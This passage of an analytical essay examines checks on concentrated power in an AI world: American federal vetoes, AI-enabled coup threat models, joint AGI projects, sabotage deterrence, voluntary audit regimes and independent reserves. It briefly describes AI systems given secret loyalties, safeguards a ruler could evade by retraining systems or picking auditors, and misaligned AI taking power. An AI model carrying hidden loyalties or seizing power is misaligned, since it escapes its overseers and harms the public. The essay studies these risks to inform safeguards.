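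Dehio's flanking powers restrained a would-be hegemon from beyond its reach. For Deudney, the members of an order restrain one another, so in principle a closed system could do without outside powers. Deudney also thought the area that needed such restraint had grown over time, because better weapons make people dangerous to one another over longer distances. Nuclear missiles have extended that area to the whole planet.

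### The American union and its breakdown

Deudney's main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argued that this union was neither a state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of states, because its members had too little autonomy. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, explains that the state governments counterbalanced the federal one. Each state had two senators, whatever its population, and its own militia. In *Federalist* No. 46, James Madison estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 30,000 men, while the states could raise nearly half a million armed citizens, so a president who tried to rule by force would have been outnumbered about 17 to one.

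These restraints depended on people who could refuse orders. In 1786 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays, and the local militia refused to suppress them. The same militia might also have refused to help a despot, though many Americans took the episode as a warning of anarchy and supported a stronger union.

The founders left unclear who had the last word. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that the people of each state were still sovereign, while Daniel Webster of Massachusetts held that a national majority was. The two sides could put off the question while free and slave states had equal numbers in the Senate. California's admission in 1850 left 16 free states and 15 slave states, and settlement of the West kept reopening the quarrel over slavery. Seven slave states left after Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860, and four more followed once fighting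 began. The states that stayed, with about 22 million people against nine million, won the war. The historian James McPherson, whom Deudney cites, notes that Americans generally treated "the United States" as plural before 1861 and as singular after 1865.

The vetoes protected only those who held them. The nearly four million people enslaved in the United States in 1860 had no veto, and the slave states had used their seats in the Senate to defend slavery. An AI order in which a few governments and companies restrained one another could similarly be stable and still oppress everyone else.

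The union was also never a closed system. Fear of foreign attack was one reason for creating it, and the Confederacy hoped in vain that Britain and France would come to its aid. The case therefore can't show whether members would keep restraining one another without a foreign threat.

Reviewers raised other doubts about using the union as a model. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, complained that Deudney did not explain how the world could reach a common government without the violence and rigid hierarchy he wanted to avoid. Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject applying the early American system internationally, according to *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*. Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, objected that procedures work only if officials are honest and public-spirited, and that "the world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions".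 This is a serious problem for an AI order, because its designers could copy the American vetoes but not the habits that made officials respect them.

### How rulers capture a veto

A ruler captures a check by taking control of the people who operate it. The Roman emperor Augustus kept the Senate and the yearly consuls, but in 23 BCE he took the powers of a tribune for life, including the veto that tribunes had once used to protect ordinary citizens from magistrates.

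Adding vetoes doesn't always make an order safer, because people who want to keep the order weak can gain control of one. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, a single deputy could block all the laws of a session. During the eighteenth century, Russia and Prussia paid deputies to block reforms this way, and by 1795 they and Austria had divided the whole country between them.

One successful capture can lead to others. Suppose a ruler needs the consent of five bodies and has a 10% chance of capturing each. If the chances are independent, the ruler will capture all five one time in 100,000. Now suppose that control of the first body lets the ruler appoint people to the other four, which raises the chance of capturing each of them to 50%. The ruler will then capture all five one time in 160.

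The four tests of an outside reserve also apply to a check inside an order. For control, someone other than the ruler must appoint and pay the people who operate the check. For strength, those people must be able to stop something the ruler wants to do. They must also be able to act before the result is irreversible, and they must be willing to do so.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, but advanced AI could do that work instead. A leader could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain a large advantage in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

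The first column of the table lists safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend. The other two columns are inferences from how each safeguard would work.

| Safeguard | Who could refuse | How a ruler could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce rules against misuse inside AI projects | Staff, and AI systems if developers train them to refuse | Dismiss the staff and retrain the systems |
| Audit AI systems for secret loyalties | Auditors, if their approval is compulsory | Choose the auditors or restrict what they see |
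| Share frontier systems with several institutions | Legislatures, courts or others with similar capabilities | Give them weaker systems or less compute |
| Buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers | Each provider, for the systems it supplies | Put pressure on all the providers, or come to depend on one |
| Increase government oversight of AI projects | Regulators | Appoint loyal regulators |

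Buying from several providers looks like the most robust of these measures against a plot inside one company. Rival developers' models share many ordinary mistakes, but they are unlikely to share a secret loyalty to one company's chief executive, because the other companies would have no reason to build it in. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's drones and one had corrupted its own, the other two-thirds would still obey the government. But this gives little protection if the head of that government is planning the coup and has legal power over all three companies.

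Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders could partly replace refusal by human soldiers. It would work only if no leader acting alone could have the systems retrained. Several people who did not depend on the leader would have to approve each change, and they would need a way to check that the system in use was the one they had approved.

Safeguards against human plotters may also help against misaligned AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems. Misaligned systems might then take power for themselves.

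The greatest difficulty is getting these safeguards adopted. Davidson and colleagues expect AI-enabled coups to come mainly from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who are largely the same people who would have to introduce the safeguards. These people have the most reason to agree while none of them knows who will be ahead when AI becomes capable enough for a coup. Once that is clear, whoever is ahead has more to lose from sharing power, and the others have less to bargain with.

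### A jointly owned AI project

A joint international project would give some vetoes to foreign governments, which a head of state cannot dismiss. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from having a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. These aims conflict, because the monopoly is meant to remove rival projects that could serve as an outside check. The vetoes inside the project would then have to prevent that slide on their own.

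The proposal draws on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat as a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or science.

In the AGI version, the United States would have 52% of the votes. The voting rule would determine what the other members could block. The table compares two possible rules with the one Intelsat used for important decisions in its first years, which required a majority to exceed the largest member's share by 12.5 percentage points.

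| Voting rule | US share | Could the United States decide alone? | Votes the others would need to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 52% | Yes | They could not |
| Two-thirds majority | 52% | No | More than 33 of their 48 points |
| Intelsat's early rule | 61% | No | More than 26 of their 39 points |

Under either of the stricter rules, the other members could stop the United States only if about 70% of their votes stayed together. It could break up the opposition by offering one or two of them better access to the technology, as Qin broke up alliances in ancient China. The United States could also veto anything the others proposed.

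Intelsat's history is somewhat encouraging. Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, so the United States gave up its majority within a decade. But this concession was much easier to make because control of telephone and television links could not have let the United States rule the other members. The Soviet Union never depended on Intelsat's voting rules, because it stayed out and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A successful AGI monopoly would make it impossible to found such a rival.

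Votes also give the other members little power if one government can seize the machines. With most of the project's data centres on American soil, a president who lost a vote could send troops to them. The AGI proposal therefore includes shared control over compute and model weights, without which the other members could only object.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes to leave AGI development to one or more companies with shareholders in many countries, under rules that a government sets. It claims that this would be more practical than a new international body, especially if AGI arrives soon. Foreign shareholders would have a financial stake and some votes, but less protection against the host government, which could change the rules or take over the company. The paper calls for measures to reduce the risk of expropriation.

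### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival governments could also keep the power to damage one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state saw that a rival was close to building an AI system that would let the rival dominate everyone else, it could threaten to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. If every great power expected this, none would have much to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they are not urging anyone to attack, and that states already have the capabilities and incentives to make such threats.

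Each capable state would in effect have a veto over the others' most dangerous projects, and a government could not get around that veto by choosing a friendly auditor for its own project. But the veto works only if states see the danger in time, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss an advance in software that needed no new data centre, or mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

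The threat of sabotage deters only while AI projects remain vulnerable to it, whereas nuclear arsenals deter best when they can survive an attack. A state that hid its chips or improved its cyber defences would make its project harder for a rival to sabotage, and the rival might then strike while it still could. The leading state's own AI might supply the better defences, so its rivals could lose the ability to stop it just when its lead became dangerous.

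MAIM is a way to prevent a single order from forming. It needs at least two independent powers, and once one government controlled all the important data centres, nobody would be left to threaten sabotage. It also would not reliably protect citizens from their own government, since a foreign state might tolerate a coup that did not threaten it.

### What was in place by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The law firm notes that the accord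 has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

Every layer ultimately answers to the company. Management runs the controls and employs the internal team, the company hires the auditor, and shareholders elect the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the board, and a committee of that board is supposed to check his company.

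Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one. The year before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it in consulting fees than in audit fees. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and can bar them from that work, a power that a voluntary accord can't give anyone.

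The accord became more specific in December but no more binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that in September the White House had been considering whether to give the accord legal force. In December the White House announced only further commitments by the companies.

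The federal government has stronger powers under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force. That body's purpose, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened its safety work.

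Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer, could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators could notice a problem during training, which would probably be early enough to act on it. But the company would control their access, because if it let them in voluntarily, it could also ask them to leave. A law that guaranteed their access and let them report directly to a regulator would partly solve this problem.

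State laws do not depend on a company's consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws carry fines but rely mainly on disclosure, and Congress could override them. They still have some value as a check the White House can't cancel by itself, roughly the role Madison wanted the states to have.

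Axios reported that the United States and China agreed to a dialogue in September 2026, along with a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue connects two governments that can't dismiss each other's officials, and it could help them tell an accident from an attack. But it lets neither inspect the other's data centres or block a project, so China's ability to check the United States still comes from its own strength, not from the dialogue.

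### What if rulers no longer need people?

All these checks rely on people whose refusal would matter. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken the effect of refusal without a coup, a sudden breakthrough or any hostile AI system. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to listen to people, even if no law changes.

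Modern governments depend on their citizens' money, much as European kings depended on money from nobles, clergy and towns. In 2024 about 84% of American federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If AI did most of the work, the government would have to raise that money from the few companies that owned the AI, and it would have more reason to please them than voters. Strikes would lose their force. Madison's comparison of a small army with a large armed population would also lose force, because a government could build machines to serve as soldiers.

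The process could also weaken checks that look independent. Suppose a legislature, a court and a regulator all rely on AI systems from the same two companies for legal research and drafting. Each still has its formal veto, and nobody has captured it as Augustus captured the tribunes' veto. But all three might miss the same problem or accept the same bad advice.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could cut the demand that pays for new data centres, or lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still count. But such a reaction would have to come early enough, and governments that feared falling behind a rival might resist it.

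Some evidence also suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. Norway began producing oil in 1971 and became rich from it but remained a democracy, whereas many oil states have never become one. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived. This supports building checks on AI early, though the comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

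Pensioners are perhaps a better comparison. They do little paid work and rarely fight, but politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Their votes matter because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result of an election. In an order run largely by AI, the AI systems would also have to carry out the result, even when the people who controlled them had lost.

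## Can a reserve be kept outside an AI order on purpose?

Governments and citizens can keep some power outside an AI order on purpose, but probably not enough to defeat a determined hegemon. They could store open-weight models, fund a frontier developer outside the United States and China, train people to run essential services without AI, or settle other worlds. The strongest of these reserves is also one of the most dangerous. The table gives rough judgements of how each one does on the four tests of an outside reserve.

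| Reserve | Main cost | Beyond a hegemon's control? | Strong enough? | In time? | Willing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Chips and electricity | Stored copies yes, new chips no | Only with a lot of hardware | Yes, if the hardware is already there | Depends on who runs them |
| Middle-power frontier developer | About $500 billion over four years | Not at first | Possibly | Only with a start years ahead | Doubtful, because members could defect |
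| Services run by people | Wages and training | Yes, if the equipment is independent too | Enough to survive, not to win | Within hours or days, with practice | Probably |
| Space settlements | Perhaps trillions of dollars | Not while they need supplies | No | No | Unknown |

### Open-weight models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are a computer file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A national library could keep copies of all the leading open models for a few thousand dollars.

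Running them costs far more, because the weights have to fit in the fast memory of AI chips. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can hold a model of that size and costs roughly half a million dollars. A reserve of 1,000 such servers would cost about $500 million before buildings and electricity, and would have only about 1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Most users also get their open models from the same place, Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia would buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia already has more than half of the market for the chips that run AI models, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), so one American company would control the main sources of both open models and the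 hardware for them.

Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make the models run fastest on its own chips. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. The sale is not final. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

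The purchase can't affect copies people have already downloaded, and developers have other ways to publish. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. The dependence on chips is more serious. If a hegemon stopped the supply, the owners of a reserve could keep running it for some years, but they couldn't expand it or replace worn-out machines. They would do better to buy the hardware in advance, from more than one manufacturer, and keep it in several countries.

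### Should developers publish the weights of their best models?

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open weights. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, they argued that open models make advanced AI cheaper to adopt, encourage competition and keep businesses from being locked into one supplier. Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models, most obviously Nvidia, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

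Events the month before provide a stronger argument. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, recount that Anthropic had just extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, though it later lifted the order. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, attributes the order to worries about domestic cybersecurity and thinks Washington barely considered its allies. No government can withdraw a model from someone who already has the weights. But if everyone rents AI from a few companies in one country, then everyone, including people who might need to oppose that country's government, depends on it for access.

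The best argument against publication is that it can't be undone and reaches everyone. If ten million people can run a model and one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder, that makes ten people whom no developer can monitor, refuse or cut off. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht described how Washington would see an open model that always stayed four months behind. Americans would have four months to prepare for each new danger before it reached "every terrorist, every non-state actor, every rogue nation".

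The signatories of the July letter accept that developers lose control over a model once they publish it, but they prefer targeted safeguards to broad restrictions. Whether targeted safeguards are enough depends largely on what defenders can do in those few months. Defenders can fix many software flaws in that time if they find them first. A new disease is much harder to prepare for. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and regulators in Britain and the United States didn't approve the first vaccines until that December. The case for publication is therefore stronger for a model whose worst use is hacking than for one that could help someone make a pathogen.

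A government could also keep a copy of a dangerous model out of a hegemon's reach without publishing it. Several countries could each hold the weights in a secure facility and agree on when to use them. Far fewer people could then misuse the model, but someone might still steal it, and citizens would have no copy to use against their own government.

### A frontier developer owned by middle powers

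Middle powers such as France, Canada and Japan have money and skilled engineers but little AI hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that each of them, acting alone, must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country adopts American or Chinese AI, its supplier can withhold the best systems or change the terms. If it avoids foreign AI, its economy and defence may fall behind. The paper proposes that these countries pool their computing power and research, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

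The full version, *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), reports that the other G7 countries together had about a fourteenth as much AI compute as the United States in October 2025. Its totals are far below Epoch AI's, so it must leave out most of the world's AI chips, and including them could change the ratio.

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that catching up would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to house them, which would need 5–6 gigawatts of power. He admits that his numbers could be far off. He proposes the European Union, Canada and Australia as founding members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend more on American security guarantees and Washington could offer them better terms for staying out. To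 discourage defection, members would commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, in a form they couldn't take back.

European capacity is far below this scale. The table's figures for JUPITER (a supercomputer in Germany), Mistral and the gigafactories come from public announcements. The comparison is rough because the chips belong to different generations.

| Project | Approximate number of AI chips |
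|---|---|
| JUPITER, running since 2025 | 24,000 |
| Mistral's own data centre, first phase as announced in 2025 | 18,000 |
| Seven EU "gigafactories", if each had the 100,000 chips first proposed | 700,000 |
| Leicht's middle-power project | 3,000,000 |

JUPITER is one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that the EU also plans a network of 19 smaller "AI factories", some of which are already running.

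Work on the gigafactories, which are large data centres for training and running AI models, has gone slowly. When the European Commission first asked who was interested, it expected four or five proposals and received 77. It opened formal bidding in July 2026, hoping to attract €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) found that only about €1 billion was committed. By late October nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

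The Commission moved the deadline for the larger sites from 12 November to 3 December. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for time to arrange funding and contracts. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* instead gives 30 December as the new deadline for the group of sites that includes Spain's bid.

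Weak demand may be a problem as well as funding. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites a report that bidders doubt there is enough demand, because few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. A reserve might be worth building even without enough customers, as a fighter aircraft is, but its owners would then have to treat it as a defence expense.

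Control is a harder problem than scale. The Commission has signed letters of intent for hardware with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, adds that any new developer would at first need American coding agents, because AI now does much of the programming in frontier companies. The US government could block access to both. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold the Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips that American companies need. This might work, but he doesn't expect South Korea to join.

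Building data centres at home doesn't solve the problem of control either. The United Arab Emirates is building a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, but Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Oracle will run it on Nvidia chips. In a dispute with Washington, the Emirates would own the buildings and the power supply but might not be able to use the machines.

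Both superpowers also make it harder for middle powers to stay uncommitted. The United States leads a supply-chain group called Pax Silica, and China founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan joined both in the summer of 2026. The State Department has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. There are some signs of independent cooperation. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier models, though Britain did not sign.

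Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to its cost. He would rather see middle powers build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and keep the factories that AI will need. Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that such integration would only deepen Europe's dependence. Another critic, guywj, objects in *The Future’s Not Set* that a $500 billion minimum may become an excuse to do nothing.

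A smaller project could still usefully maintain open models, train engineers and keep some hardware under local control, though it would not match a hegemon.

### Services that people can run without AI

A society that can't feed, heat or govern itself without AI has to accept the terms of whoever controls the AI. It has more freedom to refuse if it has people who can run essential services by hand. Nobody has tested this against an AI hegemon, but large computer failures show how well people cope when the systems they rely on stop working. The results below come mostly from the organisations that had the failures.

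| Failure | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, December 2015 | Crews drove to substations and closed the switches by hand | Power returned within one to six hours |
| Malware disabled the shipping company Maersk, June 2017 | Staff took bookings and moved containers by improvised means | About 80% of normal volume during ten days of rebuilding |
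| Ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | Workers ran plants manually | Its metal-shaping division was at roughly half output at first and 70–80% after a week |
| Ransomware hit Ireland's health service, May 2021 | Hospitals went back to paper | Many cancelled appointments, and about four months to restore over 95% of systems |

The Ukrainian crews succeeded partly because their substations still had manual controls. A more automated grid might have neither the switches nor the staff to operate them. Maersk recovered partly by luck. The malware wiped almost every copy of the data that controlled access to its network, but the company retrieved a copy from its office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected one machine before the attack.

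In other cases the backup failed along with the main system. When the network of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers went down in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service and many could not call for emergency help. Rogers engineers relied on the same network to communicate, and the company had to send some of them SIM cards from its competitors. Canada's telecoms companies later agreed to carry one another's emergency calls during major outages. An emergency plan stored on an AI system, or on a phone that needs that system, would likewise be useless if the system failed.

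Germany runs its elections largely by hand. In 2009 its Constitutional Court ruled out the voting machines then in use, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without technical expertise. In 2021 about 650,000 volunteers helped run an election with nearly 47 million voters, and officials announced a provisional result by the next morning. To falsify the count, an AI system would have to persuade or deceive a great many people in separate rooms.

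Military evidence is more mixed. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game of 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the weaker side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft, so his opponent's electronic surveillance could not intercept his messages. In the simulation, his missiles and small boats sank 16 American ships. The organisers then restored the ships and restricted what he could do. Critics say the computer model let his forces do things that real boats could not. Even if the result was realistic, one successful surprise attack does not show that the weaker side could win a war.

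Most of the cost of this kind of reserve is wages for people AI could replace. A grid company that kept 200 trained staff it would otherwise dismiss, at $80,000 a year each, would pay $16 million a year. That is cheap as insurance, but companies with competitors would have a reason to drop the reserve unless the law required it.

Skills also fade without practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop, but it suggests that a few months of relying on AI can weaken a skill that doctors still use regularly.

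All of these failures were limited and temporary, and the people dealing with them could rely on working suppliers elsewhere. These cases don't show that a country could live for years without the AI systems its factories, hospitals and farms depended on. People able to run services by hand would mainly give a government time to resist, negotiate or find help.

### Would settling space reopen the system?

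Settlements beyond Earth would give a closed world system an outside again, at least geographically. In a 1994 essay, "The Significance of the Martian Frontier", the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin argued that a society without a frontier stagnates and that Mars could provide a new one, where people would be free to try different ways of living. The title refers to Turner's lecture on the American frontier. If settlers could support themselves, a hegemon on Earth would again have neighbours, months away by spacecraft.

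The difficult part is making a reserve self-sufficient. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. Oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to about 14.5% in sixteen months, and the managers had to pump more in. The International Space Station has had a crew since 2000 and has cost more than $100 billion, but it still depends on supply ships. Elon Musk has said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people and at least a million tonnes of cargo. At $1,000 a kilogram, which is far below any price yet achieved, delivering a million tonnes of cargo alone would cost $1 trillion.

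Until a Mars settlement could supply itself, it would need medicine, computer chips and spare parts from Earth, so whoever controlled launches could control the settlement. The settlement could also do little to help anyone on Earth, because the planets are well placed for a trip only about every 26 months and the journey usually takes six to nine months.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney accepts that people may eventually be able to settle other worlds but argues that they should not try in the foreseeable future, partly because space technology is also weapons technology. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. A rock 100 metres across, moving at 20 kilometres a second, has about as much energy as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, roughly 50 megatons. People can already move such objects slightly. In 2022 NASA hit a small asteroid with a spacecraft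 and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

Deudney also expects free government to do badly in space. Settlers would live in sealed habitats, where whoever ran the air supply could threaten everyone. As settlements grew apart in culture and eventually in biology, they would become rivals, with no common government to restrain them. Earth would then have outside powers again, but these powers could easily destroy one another's habitats and might be able to bombard Earth.

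Expansion into space might not weaken a hegemon at home either. In 2002 the strategist Everett Dolman adapted Mackinder's warning about the Heartland, arguing that whoever controls low orbit can dominate the Earth. If he is right, trying to reopen the system could create the hegemony that settlers hoped to escape.

The worst dangers Deudney describes are probably centuries away, and governments might agree on rules for moving asteroids before then. But the benefit of an independent settlement is just as distant, while military competition in orbit has already begun. Settlement would almost certainly come too late to protect against an AI order that might form within decades.

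### When is a second frontier power worth the danger?

A reserve strong enough to defeat a hegemon could misuse that strength, as Rome did after rescuing the Greeks. The clearest version of this argument concerns nuclear weapons. Waltz argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, because governments that can destroy one another behave cautiously. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that organisations, not perfectly rational governments, look after the weapons, and organisations have accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode.

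The case for letting frontier AI spread resembles Waltz's for nuclear weapons. If several countries had equally strong systems, none could expect to dominate the rest, and people mistreated by one government could seek help from another. The case against is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons sit unused until somebody decides to use them, while people would use frontier models constantly and connect them to almost everything. Thieves can also copy a model, and developers can create a misaligned one without knowing it.

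Suppose that with a single frontier developer, there is a 20% chance that its owner seizes control of the world, and that adding a rival of equal strength reduces the chance of a takeover to 5%. Each developer also has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. If these chances are independent, the risk of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.98 × 0.80), or 21.6%, with one developer, and 1 − (0.98² × 0.95), or 8.8%, with two. The risk with two would be higher if the rivals raced and cut corners, because each would be more likely to cause an accident.

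| Accident risk for each of two rivals | Total risk with two developers | Total risk with one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no race) | 8.8% | 21.6% |
| 9% | 21.3% | 21.6% |
| 12% | 26.4% | 21.6% |

With these invented figures, a second developer makes the world safer until racing pushes each developer's accident risk above about 9%. People who mainly fear dictatorship will tend to want more frontier powers, and people who mainly fear misaligned AI will tend to want fewer. They can agree on the logic and still disagree about what to do, because nobody has reliable estimates of the risks.

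Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and American promises to protect allies both contributed to this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar treaty for frontier AI, together with a project in which the United States and its allies would pool money for computing infrastructure. Such a treaty would reduce the number of places where an accident could happen, but it would also leave the countries that gave up frontier AI reliant on those that kept it, and the June 2026 cut-off makes that reliance harder to accept.

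Some kinds of power can hurt a hegemon without letting their owner replace it. A leading navy was one such power in Europe, and ASML's chipmaking machines may be another today. The Netherlands could slow the growth of American AI by withholding the machines, but it could not use them to rule anyone, and withholding them would not give terrorists a new weapon. Winter-Levy and colleagues judge that leverage over supply chains is valuable to middle powers in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in those where AI threatens these countries most.

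This kind of leverage works slowly, however, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. It also lasts only until the leading country learns to make the missing part itself, which frontier AI could help it do.
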